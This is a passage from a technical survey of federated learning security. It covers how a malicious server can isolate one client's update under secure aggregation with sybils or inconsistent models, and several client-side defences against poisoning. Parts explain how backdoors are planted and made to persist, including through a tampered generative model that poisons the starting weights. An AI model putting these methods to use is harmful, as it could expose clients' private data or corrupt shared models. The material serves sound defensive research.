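to every weight, and secure aggregation then combines the updates. Variances add up, so the sum carries slightly more than the $\sigma^2c^2$ that the server would add in central DP. Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ ensures that the other clients' noise still adds up to the full amount if one client subtracts its own. The model is about as accurate as with central DP, and the server never sees an update without noise.

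The drawback is that each client depends on the others' noise. With $M = 100$, the standard deviation of a client's own noise is $\sigma c/\sqrt{99}$, about a tenth of what it would add under local DP, and in a cohort of 6,500 phones it is about an eightieth. The zCDP parameter $\rho$ is inversely proportional to the noise variance. If $\sigma = 1$, the full noise gives $\rho = 0.5$ for one round, but one client's share among 100 gives $\rho = 49.5$.

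The protection weakens gradually as more clients leave out their noise. If half of them do, the noise in the sum still has about 70% of its intended standard deviation. A client's guarantee collapses only if nearly all the other clients in its cohort are dishonest, but a server that picks the cohort can arrange this.

### Surrounding a client with sybils

Boenisch and colleagues showed how a server can get past secure aggregation and distributed DP even when they are combined. The server admits sybils to the pool and, for one round, selects a cohort of one real client and $M-1$ sybils. All the clients run the protocol, but the sybils submit zeros without noise. The sum is then the real client's update, protected only by that client's small share of the noise, and the server can try to extract training data from it.

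A server that adds fake clients, or sybils, can isolate one client's update without breaking the cryptography. It still learns only a sum, as intended, but it already knows every other term. The attack can also satisfy the condition $2t > n + n_C$. With $n = 100$ clients, of which $n_C = 99$ are sybils, and a threshold of $t = 100$, the two sides are 200 and 199. The proof then guarantees that the sum contains at least $t - n_C = 1$ honest update, which gives that update no protection. The protocol's privacy depends on the assumption that enough clients are honest, which the server can make false by adding sybils.

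In one experiment, Boenisch and colleagues varied the number of benign clients in a cohort of 50. Each client held 20 photographs from CIFAR-10, and the server sent weights designed to make single photographs easier to extract. The table shows how much of the target's data the server could separate from the rest of the sum.

| Benign clients, including the target | Share of the target's photographs individually recoverable |
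|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 |
| 2 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.633 |
| 10 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.250 |
| 30 | 0.133 |
| 40 | 0 |

For a target on its own, the paper's text gives 95% instead. The server doesn't need to replace every client with a sybil. With ten benign clients and 40 sybils, it could still isolate about eight of the target's 20 photographs.

A photograph that the server can recover individually may still be unclear, because each copy contains the target's noise. But the manipulated weights cause the same photograph to appear in the gradients of many neurons, up to 70 out of 1,000 in one test, so the server can group similar copies and average them. If the noise in 25 copies is independent, averaging reduces it to a fifth.

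Boenisch and colleagues' reconstructed photographs come from tests with very little noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $M = 100$, $\rho$ is 50 in a single round even if all the clients are honest, whereas Google's keyboard models had a $\rho$ of at most 1.86 for a whole training run. More noise would have blurred the photographs further, so they don't show how much a server could recover from a system with a strong formal guarantee. The main argument still holds, because at any $\sigma$ an isolated client has only about a tenth of the noise that its protection requires.

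The Gboard project shows that an operator can add sybils to a live system, although the researchers did so to influence what the model learned, not to isolate a client. Their 189 sybils would be numerous enough to surround one client in a cohort of 190, but a cohort of 6,500 would require 6,499. Boenisch and colleagues note that sybil devices are expensive to obtain, so they expect the attack only from those who can afford it. The sybils can still be a tiny fraction of the population, because the server needs them only in the rounds it attacks.

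### Sending clients different models

A server can also isolate an update without any fake clients. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes a server that sends the real weights to its target and altered weights to everyone else. The altered weights make the other clients' gradients zero whatever data they hold. This is easy in a network of ReLU neurons, which have zero gradients when their input $z = w \cdot x + b$ is negative. If the server sets every weight $w$ to zero and every bias $b$ to a negative number, $z$ is always negative. The sum of all the gradients is then just the target's gradient.

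The attack also works if clients train for several steps and send back their new weights. Suppose three other clients receive a weight of −1 that training cannot change, and the target receives 0.5 and trains it to 0.7. The sum is $3 \times (-1) + 0.7 = -2.3$, and the server adds 3 to get the target's weight. The server can do this with a cohort of any size, even though secure aggregation works correctly.

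In this simple form, the target sees nothing unusual, but the other clients can notice that their gradients are zero. They could refuse to continue, which would leave the server with too few participants to remove the masks.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a less conspicuous version, which uses only two parameters of an image-recognition network. The server trains the target's copy so that these parameters have nonzero gradients only if a particular photograph is in the batch. In the other clients' copies, these gradients are always zero. After aggregation, the server infers from a nonzero value that the target has the photograph. In tests on three image datasets, the server never missed a photograph that was present. Similar photographs sometimes caused false alarms, but accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 and above 96% in the worst case. The other clients are unlikely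 to notice two zero gradients, because many gradients in a well-trained network are zero.

Boenisch and colleagues point out that distributed DP still helps against this attack. The other clients are real and add their share of noise even when their gradients are zero, so the whole cohort's noise protects the target's update. The formal guarantee doesn't change, because DP already allows for an attacker who knows everyone else's data. Pasquini and colleagues agree that enough noise can protect the update, but raise two objections. Any information that does leak is known to come from the target, whereas in an ordinary sum it could have come from anyone in the cohort. And if the server also controls some of the clients, those clients can leave out their noise.

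| | Sybil attack | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| What the server must control | Admissions and the choice of cohort | The weights each client receives |
| Other clients in the cohort | Fake | Real, but unaware |
| Noise protecting the target under distributed DP | Its own share | The whole cohort's |
| What clients would have to check | Who the others are | Whether everyone has the same weights |

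A sybil attack is hard against hospitals that know one another, because they would notice if most of the participants in a project were strangers. The server could still easily send them different models, unless they compare the models they receive.

### Checking that everyone has the same model

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends that clients check that they all hold the same model. Pasquini and colleagues give two ways to do this. In the first, each client signs a short fingerprint of its weights and sends it to the others through the server, and all clients stop if the fingerprints differ. The signatures prevent the server from replacing a fingerprint in transit. The check takes an extra round of communication, though clients can sometimes combine it with the key exchange.

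The second method needs no extra round. Each client in a pair generates its mask from both their shared secret and the weights it received. The masks cancel as usual if both clients received the same weights. If even one number differs, the masks are unrelated and the server gets a meaningless sum.

Both methods rely on a PKI, and neither stops a server that sends the same manipulated weights to everyone. They also don't protect against sybils, because the server can give its sybils the same weights as the target. In asynchronous training, clients work at their own pace and may legitimately train on different versions of the model, so a mismatch does not prove an attack. Pasquini and colleagues considered this case an open problem.

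Boenisch and colleagues suggest publishing each version of the model, for instance on a blockchain, so that the server cannot change it afterwards. Outsiders could then study every intermediate version, which may reveal something about the training data. They consider this risk acceptable, since hundreds or thousands of devices receive each version anyway.

### Keeping sybils out of the cohort

A PKI is the usual defence against sybils, but it only proves that a message came from the owner of a certain key. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, objects that this does not show whether the owner is trustworthy. The objection is sound, although Gilbert goes too far in claiming that Bonawitz and colleagues required a server that follows the protocol, since they also covered malicious servers. Boenisch and colleagues similarly object that a server could register its sybils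 in the PKI before training starts. A PKI prevents the server from inventing clients mid-round, but it keeps sybils out only if whoever issues the keys checks that each key belongs to a separate, real participant.

Zero-knowledge proofs do not solve this problem either. They let a client show that it computed its gradient and added its noise correctly without revealing its data, but sybils can pass this test by following the protocol. The server knows the sybils' gradients and noise, so it can subtract both from the sum. Existing methods that detect sybils by comparing gradients assume that the server running them is honest.

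Verifiable sampling prevents the server from choosing the cohort. In Flamingo, which Bell-Clark and colleagues compare with Willow, a random beacon (a public source of random numbers that the server does not control) can determine the participants in each round. If sybils make up 10% of the pool, the chance that a client's 49 peers in a random cohort of 50 are all sybils is $0.1^{49}$, or $10^{-49}$. If they make up 99%, the chance is $0.99^{49}$, or about 61%. With a million real clients, reaching 99% would take 99 million sybils, whereas the server needs only 49 if it picks the cohort itself. Random sampling therefore works much better when registering sybils is expensive than when it is free.

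The server could still claim that honest clients in a random cohort had dropped out, but the threshold limits how many it can exclude. In a cohort of 100 with ten sybils and $t = 67$, the sum contains at least 57 honest updates. Each client can allow for this worst case by adding noise with variance $\sigma^2c^2/57$. If all 90 honest clients then take part, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is only about a quarter larger than necessary.

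Flamingo requires a PKI for all clients, and many of those chosen for a round must be online when it starts. Bell-Clark and colleagues consider this unrealistic for phones, so they designed Willow to accept whichever clients connect. Letting clients join freely with a single message is convenient for real phones, but it also makes it easy for sybils to join.

Other designs decentralise the choice of participants. Clients can decide when to take part, so the server cannot summon a particular person. This defence is only partial, since the server could wait until its target volunteers and then reject everyone else. Biscotti, a blockchain-based system, chooses participants by their past behaviour, and a client earns a good record by sending updates close to those of others. Boenisch and colleagues object that a sybil could build up such a record and still neglect duties that nobody measures,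 such as adding noise. In 2023 they knew of no major deployment that used any of these designs.

They would prefer a cryptographic protocol that adds enough noise to the sum before the server sees it, regardless of what individual clients do. At the time, they knew of no such protocol and expected that any would require too many resources for large models. In 2026, Gascón and Raykova described a system that comes close. Committees of clients help decrypt only a total with DP noise added, and the server's part runs inside TEEs. However, Google plans to use the system for statistics about an Android safety service, not for training models.

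Without such a protocol, a client that can't identify the others in its cohort or check how the server picked them has to supply all its own protection. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should join only if they trust the server or can add enough noise locally. Gilbert proposes a compromise in which each client adds more noise as the cohort grows, because averaging over more clients dilutes the noise. But the client then needs to know the size of the cohort, and most phones learn it from the server.

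## Defences against poisoned models that run on clients

Most defences against poisoning need the server to read individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Defences that change how clients train can avoid this conflict, because they work whether or not the server sees each update. Few researchers have studied such defences. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 leading papers and found that most defences run on the server, before it combines the updates.

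### Why poison persists

A model can stay poisoned long after the attackers have gone. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) observed in *FL-WBC* that a shared model kept misclassifying the attackers' chosen images for many rounds, even though every later client trained honestly. Robust aggregation cannot help at that stage because there are no malicious updates left to filter.

Honest training reverses a change to the weights only where the change affects the slope of the error on honest clients' data. Suppose attackers shift two weights by 1 each. The honest clients' error has a curvature of 2 in the first weight, meaning that its slope changes by 2 when the weight moves by 1. The error is flat in the second weight, with a curvature of 0. With a step size of 0.1, each honest training step multiplies the first shift by $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$, leaving about 1% of it after 20 steps. Each step multiplies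 the second shift by $1 - 0.1 \times 0 = 1$, so all of it remains. The attack survives if the second weight matters for the attackers' images.

In a model with many weights, a matrix called the Hessian, $H$, holds the curvatures. The directions in which it is zero form its kernel. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the model that honest training would have produced by round $t$ and the actual one. For $K$ honest clients with equal weight, Sun and colleagues estimate that

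$$\hat\delta_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \in S_t}\left[\prod_{i}\left(I - \eta H^k_{t,i}\right)\right]\hat\delta_{t-1}$$

where $i$ counts the local training steps. If $\hat\delta_{t-1}$ lies in the kernel of every client's Hessian, the product leaves it unchanged. Sun and colleagues checked this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, by multiplying the Hessian by the attackers' shift after each of ten attacks. The result was 3.56 for the first attack and at most 0.07 for the other nine, so nearly all the shifts lay in flat directions.

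The Hessian depends on the clients' data, so an ordinary server cannot compute it. Sun and colleagues therefore moved the defence to the clients.

### Noise where the error is flat

In FL-WBC, short for "White Blood Cell for Federated Learning", each benign client adds noise to the weights in which its error looks flat. Computing the full Hessian would take too long, so the client looks for weights whose gradient barely changes from one training step to the next. At step $i$ it does the following:

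1. It takes an ordinary training step from $W_i$ to $\hat W_{i+1} = W_i - \eta \nabla F(W_i)$, where $F$ is its error on the current batch.
2. It draws a random number for every weight from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Together these numbers form $\Upsilon_i$.
3. It builds a mask $M_i$, which is 1 for the weights that will receive noise and 0 for the rest.
4. It adds the noise to the selected weights.

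The mask and the final update are

$$M_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|(\hat W_{i+1} - W_i) - (W_i - W_{i-1})\right| / \eta \le |\Upsilon_i| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$W_{i+1} = \hat W_{i+1} + \eta\, \Upsilon_i \odot M_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. Each bracket in the mask is one step's change in the weights. Leaving aside earlier noise, dividing their difference by $\eta$ gives the change in the gradient. If a weight's gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the client draws 0.4, the change of 0.7 exceeds the draw, and the client adds nothing. If another weight's gradient goes from 0.30 to 0.31 and the client draws −0.4, the change of 0.01 is smaller than the draw, and the client moves the weight by $-0.4\eta$.

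The noise has a mean of zero, so it moves a poisoned weight at random rather than back to its old value, which disturbs the pattern that the attack depends on. The test for flatness is also rough, because a gradient may barely change when the last step was short. A client needs extra storage only for two earlier copies of the model.

Sun and colleagues tested FL-WBC on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients per round. Each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round, in which five of the clients were malicious and trained the model to misclassify one chosen image. They counted the model as recovered once its confidence in the wrong answer fell below 50%. With FL-WBC at $s = 0.4$, the model recovered within five rounds on both datasets, with IID and non-IID data. With median or trimmed-mean aggregation on the server, recovery took more than ten rounds, even when the trimmed mean discarded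 80% of the values.

This comparison puts the server-side rules at a disadvantage, because an attack by half the cohort leaves the median without an honest majority. Neither rule can remove the poison once it is in the model. Both did better when the attackers used ten images instead of one, which takes up more directions and leaves fewer of them flat. With ten images, the median needed five to eight rounds, depending on the data, while the trimmed mean needed six to nine in most settings and more than ten in one.

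Adding noise to every weight, as central and local DP do, was less efficient than FL-WBC. With IID data and one target image, FL-WBC could remove the attack in one round while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. With the same loss of accuracy, both forms of DP needed more than five rounds. With non-IID data, FL-WBC needed up to five rounds and DP more than ten. Non-IID data make the problem harder because a client with only a few classes trains only some of the weights, so there are more ways to change the weights with little effect on its error.

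Sun and colleagues argue that "no effective attack can be adapted" to their defence, but they do not test this. Their reasons are that attackers cannot see benign clients' data, do not know which clients will take part next, and cannot predict the noise. However, attackers who know only the distribution of the noise could simulate it while training and look for a malicious change that survives. They could also attack more often. In the experiments, an attack came every ten rounds on average, which left time for a five-round recovery, but attackers who took part in every round would leave no time to recover.

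The proof that training still converges with FL-WBC assumes that each client's error is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Such an error has no flat directions, so the proof does not cover the situation that FL-WBC is meant to repair.

### Bursts of attackers

A server-side rule may fail in a single round even if attackers are rare overall. Suppose 10% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random. On average, one of them is an attacker, and Krum can tolerate three. But about 1.3% of cohorts contain four or more, so a run of 200 rounds will exceed Krum's limit two or three times on average.

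In *LeadFL*, Zhu, Roos and Chen (2023) found that such bursts can get past existing server-side defences. In their method, benign clients add a regularisation term to the error they minimise during training. The term acts on the curvature directly, whereas FL-WBC adds random noise. In the formula from Sun and colleagues, the term has to bring the factor $1 - \eta h$ close to zero to erase an earlier attack, which happens when the curvature $h$ is close to $1/\eta$. Zhu and colleagues describe the term's effect as nullifying the Hessian, but in this formula zero curvature would preserve the attack completely.

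LeadFL works together with a server-side rule. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, backdoors often had a success rate above 75% against the best existing defences, and adding LeadFL often reduced that rate to less than 10%. LeadFL also reduced accuracy less than the other client-side defences they tested.

### Training against reconstructed triggers

FL-WBC and LeadFL weaken an attack without identifying it. In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), clients instead try to work out what the backdoor's trigger looks like. FLIP was designed for triggers that are a fixed patch, such as a small square in the corner of a picture.

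A client that suspects a backdoor leading to class $t$ looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign its own pictures to $t$. It describes the patch by a mask $m$, which gives the position, and a pattern $p$, which gives the colours. Stamping the patch on a picture $x$ produces $x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$. The client then adjusts $m$ and $p$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(M(x'), t) + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

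The first term is small when the model $M$ assigns the stamped picture to $t$, and the second is small when the patch covers few pixels. A backdoor makes small patches effective, so the search tends to find a patch close to the real trigger.

The client stamps the patch on some of its pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains on them along with its ordinary data. If the patch makes the model label pictures of dogs as "cat", the client trains it to answer "dog" when the patch is present. When the server averages the updates, the client's update counteracts the attackers' updates. The training also lowers the model's confidence on inputs with the real trigger, so users of the finished model can reject low-confidence answers.

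Searching for a patch between every pair of classes is slow, because ten classes make 90 pairs when each direction is counted separately. The client first runs one search per target class and uses the results to pick the most promising pairs. A client with non-IID data may lack pictures of some classes, so it searches in both directions only if it has more than five pictures of each class in the pair, and otherwise only from the class it has.

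Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP on two sets of small greyscale images and on CIFAR-10. When attackers took part continuously, most existing defences left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%, while FLIP reduced it to around 15%. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently good reconstruction of the trigger reduces the ASR, though only for a model with a single layer of weights.

Newer attacks change the trigger. In A3FL, the attackers optimise it against the shared model while training continues. *FedBAP* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares A3FL with BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, and LP, which poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor. The experiments used non-IID data and 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. The table shows the percentages for average attack success over the last 20 of 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 and for accuracy on ordinary pictures under BadNets.

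| Defence | BadNets | LP | A3FL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 91.3 | 100 | 85.8 |
| Krum | 1.3 | 94.0 | 10.4 | 44.0 |
| FLTrust | 88.6 | 29.3 | 100 | 77.9 |
| FLIP | 4.4 | 8.6 | 100 | 86.0 |
| FedBAP | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 90.0 |

FLIP worked well against BadNets and LP without reducing accuracy, but did nothing against A3FL. A3FL's 100% success rate may be overstated. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found an error in the published A3FL code that let poisoned images have impossible pixel values, and fixing it made the attack much less effective. Even so, in their tests on CIFAR-10, A3FL succeeded at least 90% of the time against most server-side rules. IBA, another attack that optimises its trigger, reached 100% against all but one of the rules.

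Dao and colleagues also noticed that the IBA trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything. Such a trigger exploits features that the model has learned from honest data, so removing every malicious update would still leave the model vulnerable. Clients would have to make the model itself more robust, as FLIP tries to do.

FedBAP does this with stronger artificial triggers. Each client searches for the smallest effective mask, as in FLIP, and the server averages these masks and keeps the pixels whose average is at least 0.5. Each client then finds a pattern for this common mask that disturbs the model's internal representation of the client's pictures as much as possible, and trains the model to give correct answers anyway. As the model learns to resist the pattern, the training has less effect, so the server tells clients to strengthen the pattern.

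Adjusting the strength turned out to be essential. In a test with BadNets, removing this adjustment raised the attack's average success from 1.6% to 97.3%, while using a random pattern instead of an optimised one raised it only to 2.3%. How much the strength should change at each step depends on the threat. When 40% of clients used A3FL, Yan and colleagues had to triple the step size, and quadrupling it reduced accuracy. They knew which attack they faced when they chose these values, but a real operator would have to guess.

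These results also show how much the choice of attack matters. Khan and colleagues found that 40% of the papers they surveyed used only simple attacks, and about 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which even undefended models resist poisoning fairly well.

### Learning cautiously from a damaged model

Attackers may want to ruin the model instead of planting a backdoor. *FedDefender* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) prepares clients for such attacks by exposing their models to small amounts of false information.

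For each batch, the client creates a second version with some wrong labels. It replaces each example's label with that of another example that the model considers similar, which makes about 5% to 20% of the labels wrong. The client then takes a trial step on the false labels and asks how the original weights $\theta$ should change so that the model would still give correct answers after such a step:

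$$\tilde\theta = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, \text{false labels}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta;\, \text{true labels})$$

It discards $\tilde\theta$ afterwards. The model thus learns weights that tolerate a bad update, without keeping the bad update itself.

In a second stage, the client uses the shared model as a teacher, a technique known as knowledge distillation. The shared model has learned from data that the client lacks, but may be damaged. The client therefore compares its answer $F(x)$ with the correct label $y$ and trains towards a blend,

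$$\hat y = (1-\alpha)\, y + \alpha\, F(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the two. If the shared model is certain that a picture of a cat shows a dog, $\alpha$ is zero and the client uses only its own label. The client also applies this lesson only to the early and middle layers, through an extra output attached there, because the last layers of a network are the most prone to memorising errors. It then trains the two outputs to agree.

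Park and colleagues tested FedDefender with 20 clients, four of them malicious and ten active per round. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, without and with FedDefender. In the first attack, malicious clients train on random labels. In LIE and STAT-OPT, they use information about the honest updates to hide their own or to push the model in the wrong direction.

| Rule on the server | Random labels | LIE | STAT-OPT |
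|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.8 → 78.2 | 73.4 → 79.7 | 73.7 → 79.8 |
| Median | 62.0 → 73.0 | 55.7 → 60.6 | 53.4 → 60.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.5 → 81.1 | 39.2 → 42.9 | 64.5 → 82.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.1 → 81.9 | 41.5 → 46.3 | 75.6 → 82.3 |

FedDefender improved accuracy in every case, but it could not make up for an aggregation rule that had failed. Under the LIE attack, clients using FedDefender reached 79.7% accuracy with plain averaging but only 42.9% with the trimmed mean. Part of the gain from FedDefender may come from better training, since distillation also stops clients with non-IID data from drifting apart.

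### Voting on the new model

In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) left training unchanged and had clients inspect the model. They reasoned that attackers can tune a backdoor to pass tests on their own data but cannot know how it will affect data held by thousands of other people.

After each round, the server picks a group of clients at random and sends them the new model together with a history of recently accepted ones. Each client runs every version on its own labelled data and measures, class by class, how the errors change from one version to the next. For each class $y$, it computes two differences between an old version $f$ and a new one $f'$:

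$$v^s_y = \mathrm{err}(f)^{y \to *} - \mathrm{err}(f')^{y \to *}, \qquad v^t_y = \mathrm{err}(f)^{* \to y} - \mathrm{err}(f')^{* \to y}$$

Here $\mathrm{err}^{y \to *}$ is the share of the client's examples that belong to class $y$ but get another label, and $\mathrm{err}^{* \to y}$ is the share that wrongly get the label $y$. If the old version mislabelled 3% of the pictures as birds and the new one mislabels 8%, then $v^t$ for "bird" is −0.05. With ten classes, the client has 20 such numbers for each new version. If these numbers are unusually far from those of earlier versions, the client votes to reject the model. The server returns to the previous model if at least $q$ clients vote to reject the new one.

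The threshold $q$ has to allow for malicious voters and for honest ones who lack the data to judge. Suppose two of ten voters are malicious, and six of the eight honest voters judge correctly. A poisoned model then gets at least six votes to reject, while a clean one gets at most four, two from malicious voters and two from mistaken honest ones, so a threshold of five or six separates them. Andreina and colleagues set $q = \rho(n - n_M)$, where $n$ is the number of voters, $n_M$ the number of malicious ones and $\rho$ the share of honest voters who judge correctly.

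In the tests, an attacker tried to replace the whole model in one round, for example so that it labelled cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the ten voters held such pictures. With 20 earlier changes to compare and a threshold of five, the clients caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. They made no errors on a set of handwritten characters, but with only ten earlier changes to compare, they missed every attack on that set.

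Andreina and colleagues also let the attacker adjust the update until it passed the same test on the attacker's own data. The clients then missed 11% of attacks in one of three set-ups and none in the other two. These attackers still tried to insert the backdoor in a single round. BaFFLe checks only for unusual jumps, so it may miss a backdoor that grows a little each round.

BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because clients judge only the combined model. However, for the image network in these tests, which has about 11 million weights, a voting client has to download roughly a gigabyte of earlier models unless it has kept them from previous rounds.

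### Poison from the server's side

In all these experiments, the attackers are among the clients. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies models that are already poisoned when the clients receive them.

Training goes faster if the shared model starts from reasonable weights instead of random ones. A server without its own data can first train the model on artificial examples from a large generative model. In this attack, the attacker tampers with the generative model so that a fifth of its examples contain a trigger and a false label. Training on these examples puts a backdoor in the starting weights, which the server unknowingly sends to every client. The clients then train honestly on clean data.

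The table compares attack success rates (%) for honest training, training with one client that poisons its own data, and training that starts from a poisoned model. Training involved 100 clients with IID data, 15 of which took part in each of the 50 rounds.

| Task | No attack | One poisoned client | Poisoned starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood of film reviews | 22.3 | 65.8 | 99.8 |
| Topic of news articles | 1.2 | 7.5 | 93.8 |
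| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.1 | 6.0 | 74.4 |

Accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one percentage point, so users would not have noticed. The poisoned client is a weak comparison because it did not enlarge its updates. In a second set-up, where all ten clients took part in every round, the poisoned client succeeded about as often on text as the poisoned starting model.

The backdoor declined only slightly over the 50 rounds, which is consistent with the finding that honest training barely changes the weights along flat directions. Defences that look for unusual updates cannot detect the backdoor, because every update is honest. The server is honest too, so a trustworthy operator may still distribute a poisoned model if it obtained part of its training data or starting weights from someone else.

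Li and colleagues did not test client-side defences against this attack, so these predictions are based on how each defence works. FL-WBC might help, because it adds noise in flat directions regardless of how the poison got there. FLIP should find a patch trigger in a poisoned starting model as easily as one that arrives later, but it would probably miss the triggers in these experiments, which were words and a natural object in a photograph. BaFFLe would probably fail, because every model in the history would contain the same backdoor, leaving no change between versions to detect.

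### Whether these defences need an honest server

Nguyen and colleagues, in the survey of backdoors, describe client-side defences as a way to keep the model robust without a trusted server. The defences themselves do not bear this out. Park and colleagues assume that the server is "trustworthy and performs the required task faithfully", and Yan and colleagues write, "We assume that the server is honest." Sun and colleagues present FL-WBC as a complement to server-side rules, and Zhu and colleagues present LeadFL in the same way. Each method leaves the server with work that it must do honestly:

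| Defence | What benign clients do | What they rely on the server to do |
|---|---|---|
| FL-WBC | Add noise where the error looks flat | Average the updates and send back the result |
| LeadFL | Add a term to the training error | The same, and apply a robust rule |
| FLIP | Reconstruct triggers and train against them | Average the updates and send back the result |
| FedBAP | The same, with a common mask | Merge the masks, set the strength and average the updates |
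| FedDefender | Train against false labels and learn selectively from the shared model | Average the updates, usually with a robust rule |
| BaFFLe | Test the model and vote | Pick the voters, send them the real model and history, and obey the vote |

A malicious server can defeat the first five defences by ignoring what the clients send. It can also average the updates correctly and then add its own backdoor to the result. In its original tests, FL-WBC took up to five rounds to remove an attack, but a malicious server can put the backdoor back in every round. The server can also follow the protocol until training ends and alter the model just before releasing it.

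With FedBAP, the server can act less conspicuously by setting the strength of the defence to almost zero, because clients would see only a number that is supposed to vary. With BaFFLe, the server can send a clean model to voters and a poisoned one to everyone else, choose its own sybils as voters, or ignore the result of the vote.

Giving clients more to check can close some of these gaps. Voters could sign their votes and publish a fingerprint of the model they tested, so that other clients could count the votes themselves and check that their own copy matches. But the votes are weak evidence if the server picks the voters, so this also requires random selection outside the server's control and a reliable way to keep out sybils.

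The operator may also control the defence. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the server's training protocol normally determines which clients run a client-side defence, and on phones the operator usually supplies the app. Clients must also be willing to run the defence, since reconstructing triggers takes extra computing time.

These methods fit best with an honest-but-curious server, which averages correctly but may try to read the updates. Clients can use FL-WBC or FLIP with plain averaging, so secure aggregation can hide their individual updates. LeadFL is harder to combine with secure aggregation because it relies on server-side rules that normally require access to each update. None of these methods protects data by itself. FL-WBC adds noise to only some weights and does not clip the update, so it gives no differential privacy guarantee.

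### What a client can do alone

A client that receives a poisoned model can repair its copy, adapt it to its own data or reject it. If the client only needs a safe copy for its own use, the server does not have to fix the model.

A hospital could repair the finished model by downloading it, searching for triggers as in FLIP, training against those it finds and keeping the result. Neither this nor rejecting answers with low confidence needs help from the server. In *SPFL* (2023), each benign client purifies its own copy and uses features from earlier purified versions to guide training on each new shared model. But a client's data limits its repair. The published results for FLIP and FL-WBC come from many clients whose work the server averaged. A single client with few examples, or none of some classes, may miss a trigger that the group would have found.

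Personalisation means keeping a separate model that stays close to the shared one but fits the client's own data. Ditto, which Khan and colleagues list among the few defences in local training, does this by choosing personal weights $v$ that minimise

$$F_k(v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v - w \rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is the client's error, $w$ the shared weights and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull towards them. Suppose the model has one weight, attackers have moved the shared value to 10, and the client's error is $\frac{1}{2}(v-1)^2$, which is smallest at 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the client ends up at about 1.8. With $\lambda = 1$, it ends up at 5.5.

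This limits the damage from an attack meant to ruin the model, but flat directions are still a problem. If the client's error does not depend on a weight, only the second term affects that weight, and the client copies the poisoned value of 10 exactly, however small $\lambda$ is. Personalisation can therefore make the model more accurate on the client's ordinary data while leaving a backdoor intact.

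A client can also test each new model with BaFFLe's procedure and keep the old one if the new one looks suspicious. Andreina and colleagues note that anyone with labelled data and enough earlier models could do this. Testing alone raises more false alarms than voting as a group. In their CIFAR-10 test, the server alone, using 1% of the data (about as much as one client held), caught every attack but rejected 13.6% of clean models, compared with 2.9% for the ten voting clients. A client with few examples of some classes would probably do worse.

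How much a client loses by refusing the shared model depends on the task. In the two farming experiments described earlier, sites that trained alone did much worse than the noise-free shared model at outlining leaves, but some came close to it at predicting water loss. Those sites could have left the project and lost little. A phone's owner rarely has this choice, because the company that trains the model also decides which version the app uses.

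## Filtering harmful updates that the server cannot read

Secure aggregation hides poisoned updates as well as honest ones. If five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 with masks that cancel when summed, the server learns only the total, 54. It cannot work out a median or a Krum score from that total, which could equally have come from five honest clients with values near 10.8. It also cannot trace the damage to one client afterwards. Cryptographers have found several ways to filter hidden updates, but each needs its own assumptions about who is honest.

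### Proving that an update obeys a rule

Clients can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an update passes a test without revealing the update. Each client first sends its update in a hidden form that it cannot change later, then sends the proof. The server leaves out any client whose proof fails. The usual test is a norm bound, which requires the norm of the update $u$ to be at most a threshold $\tau$.

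*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes three systems of this kind. RoFL and ELSA support only simple tests such as norm bounds. EIFFeL supports more, but needs public data to set the thresholds. RoFL and EIFFeL work with a single server, which must still check the proofs and act on them honestly.

A valid proof shows that an update passed the test, but not that the update is harmless. Suppose $\tau = 5$ and an honest client sends $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. An attacker can send $(-3, -4)$, truthfully prove that its length is also 5, and cancel the honest client's work. Replacing an honest update with a malicious one inside the bound moves the sum by at most $2\tau$, so $m$ attackers among $n$ clients can move the average by up to

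$$\frac{2m\tau}{n}$$

With 10 attackers among 100 clients and $\tau = 5$, that is a distance of 1 per round, and the attackers can push in the same direction each round. A stricter proof could show that a client ran the training program correctly, but if the client has labelled stop signs as speed limit signs, correct training on those labels still poisons the model.

Choi and colleagues tested several rules against attackers who knew the rule and searched for the most damaging updates that would pass it. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy after 500 rounds. The last row is their own system, which tests updates on other clients' data.

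| Rule | Handwritten digits | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
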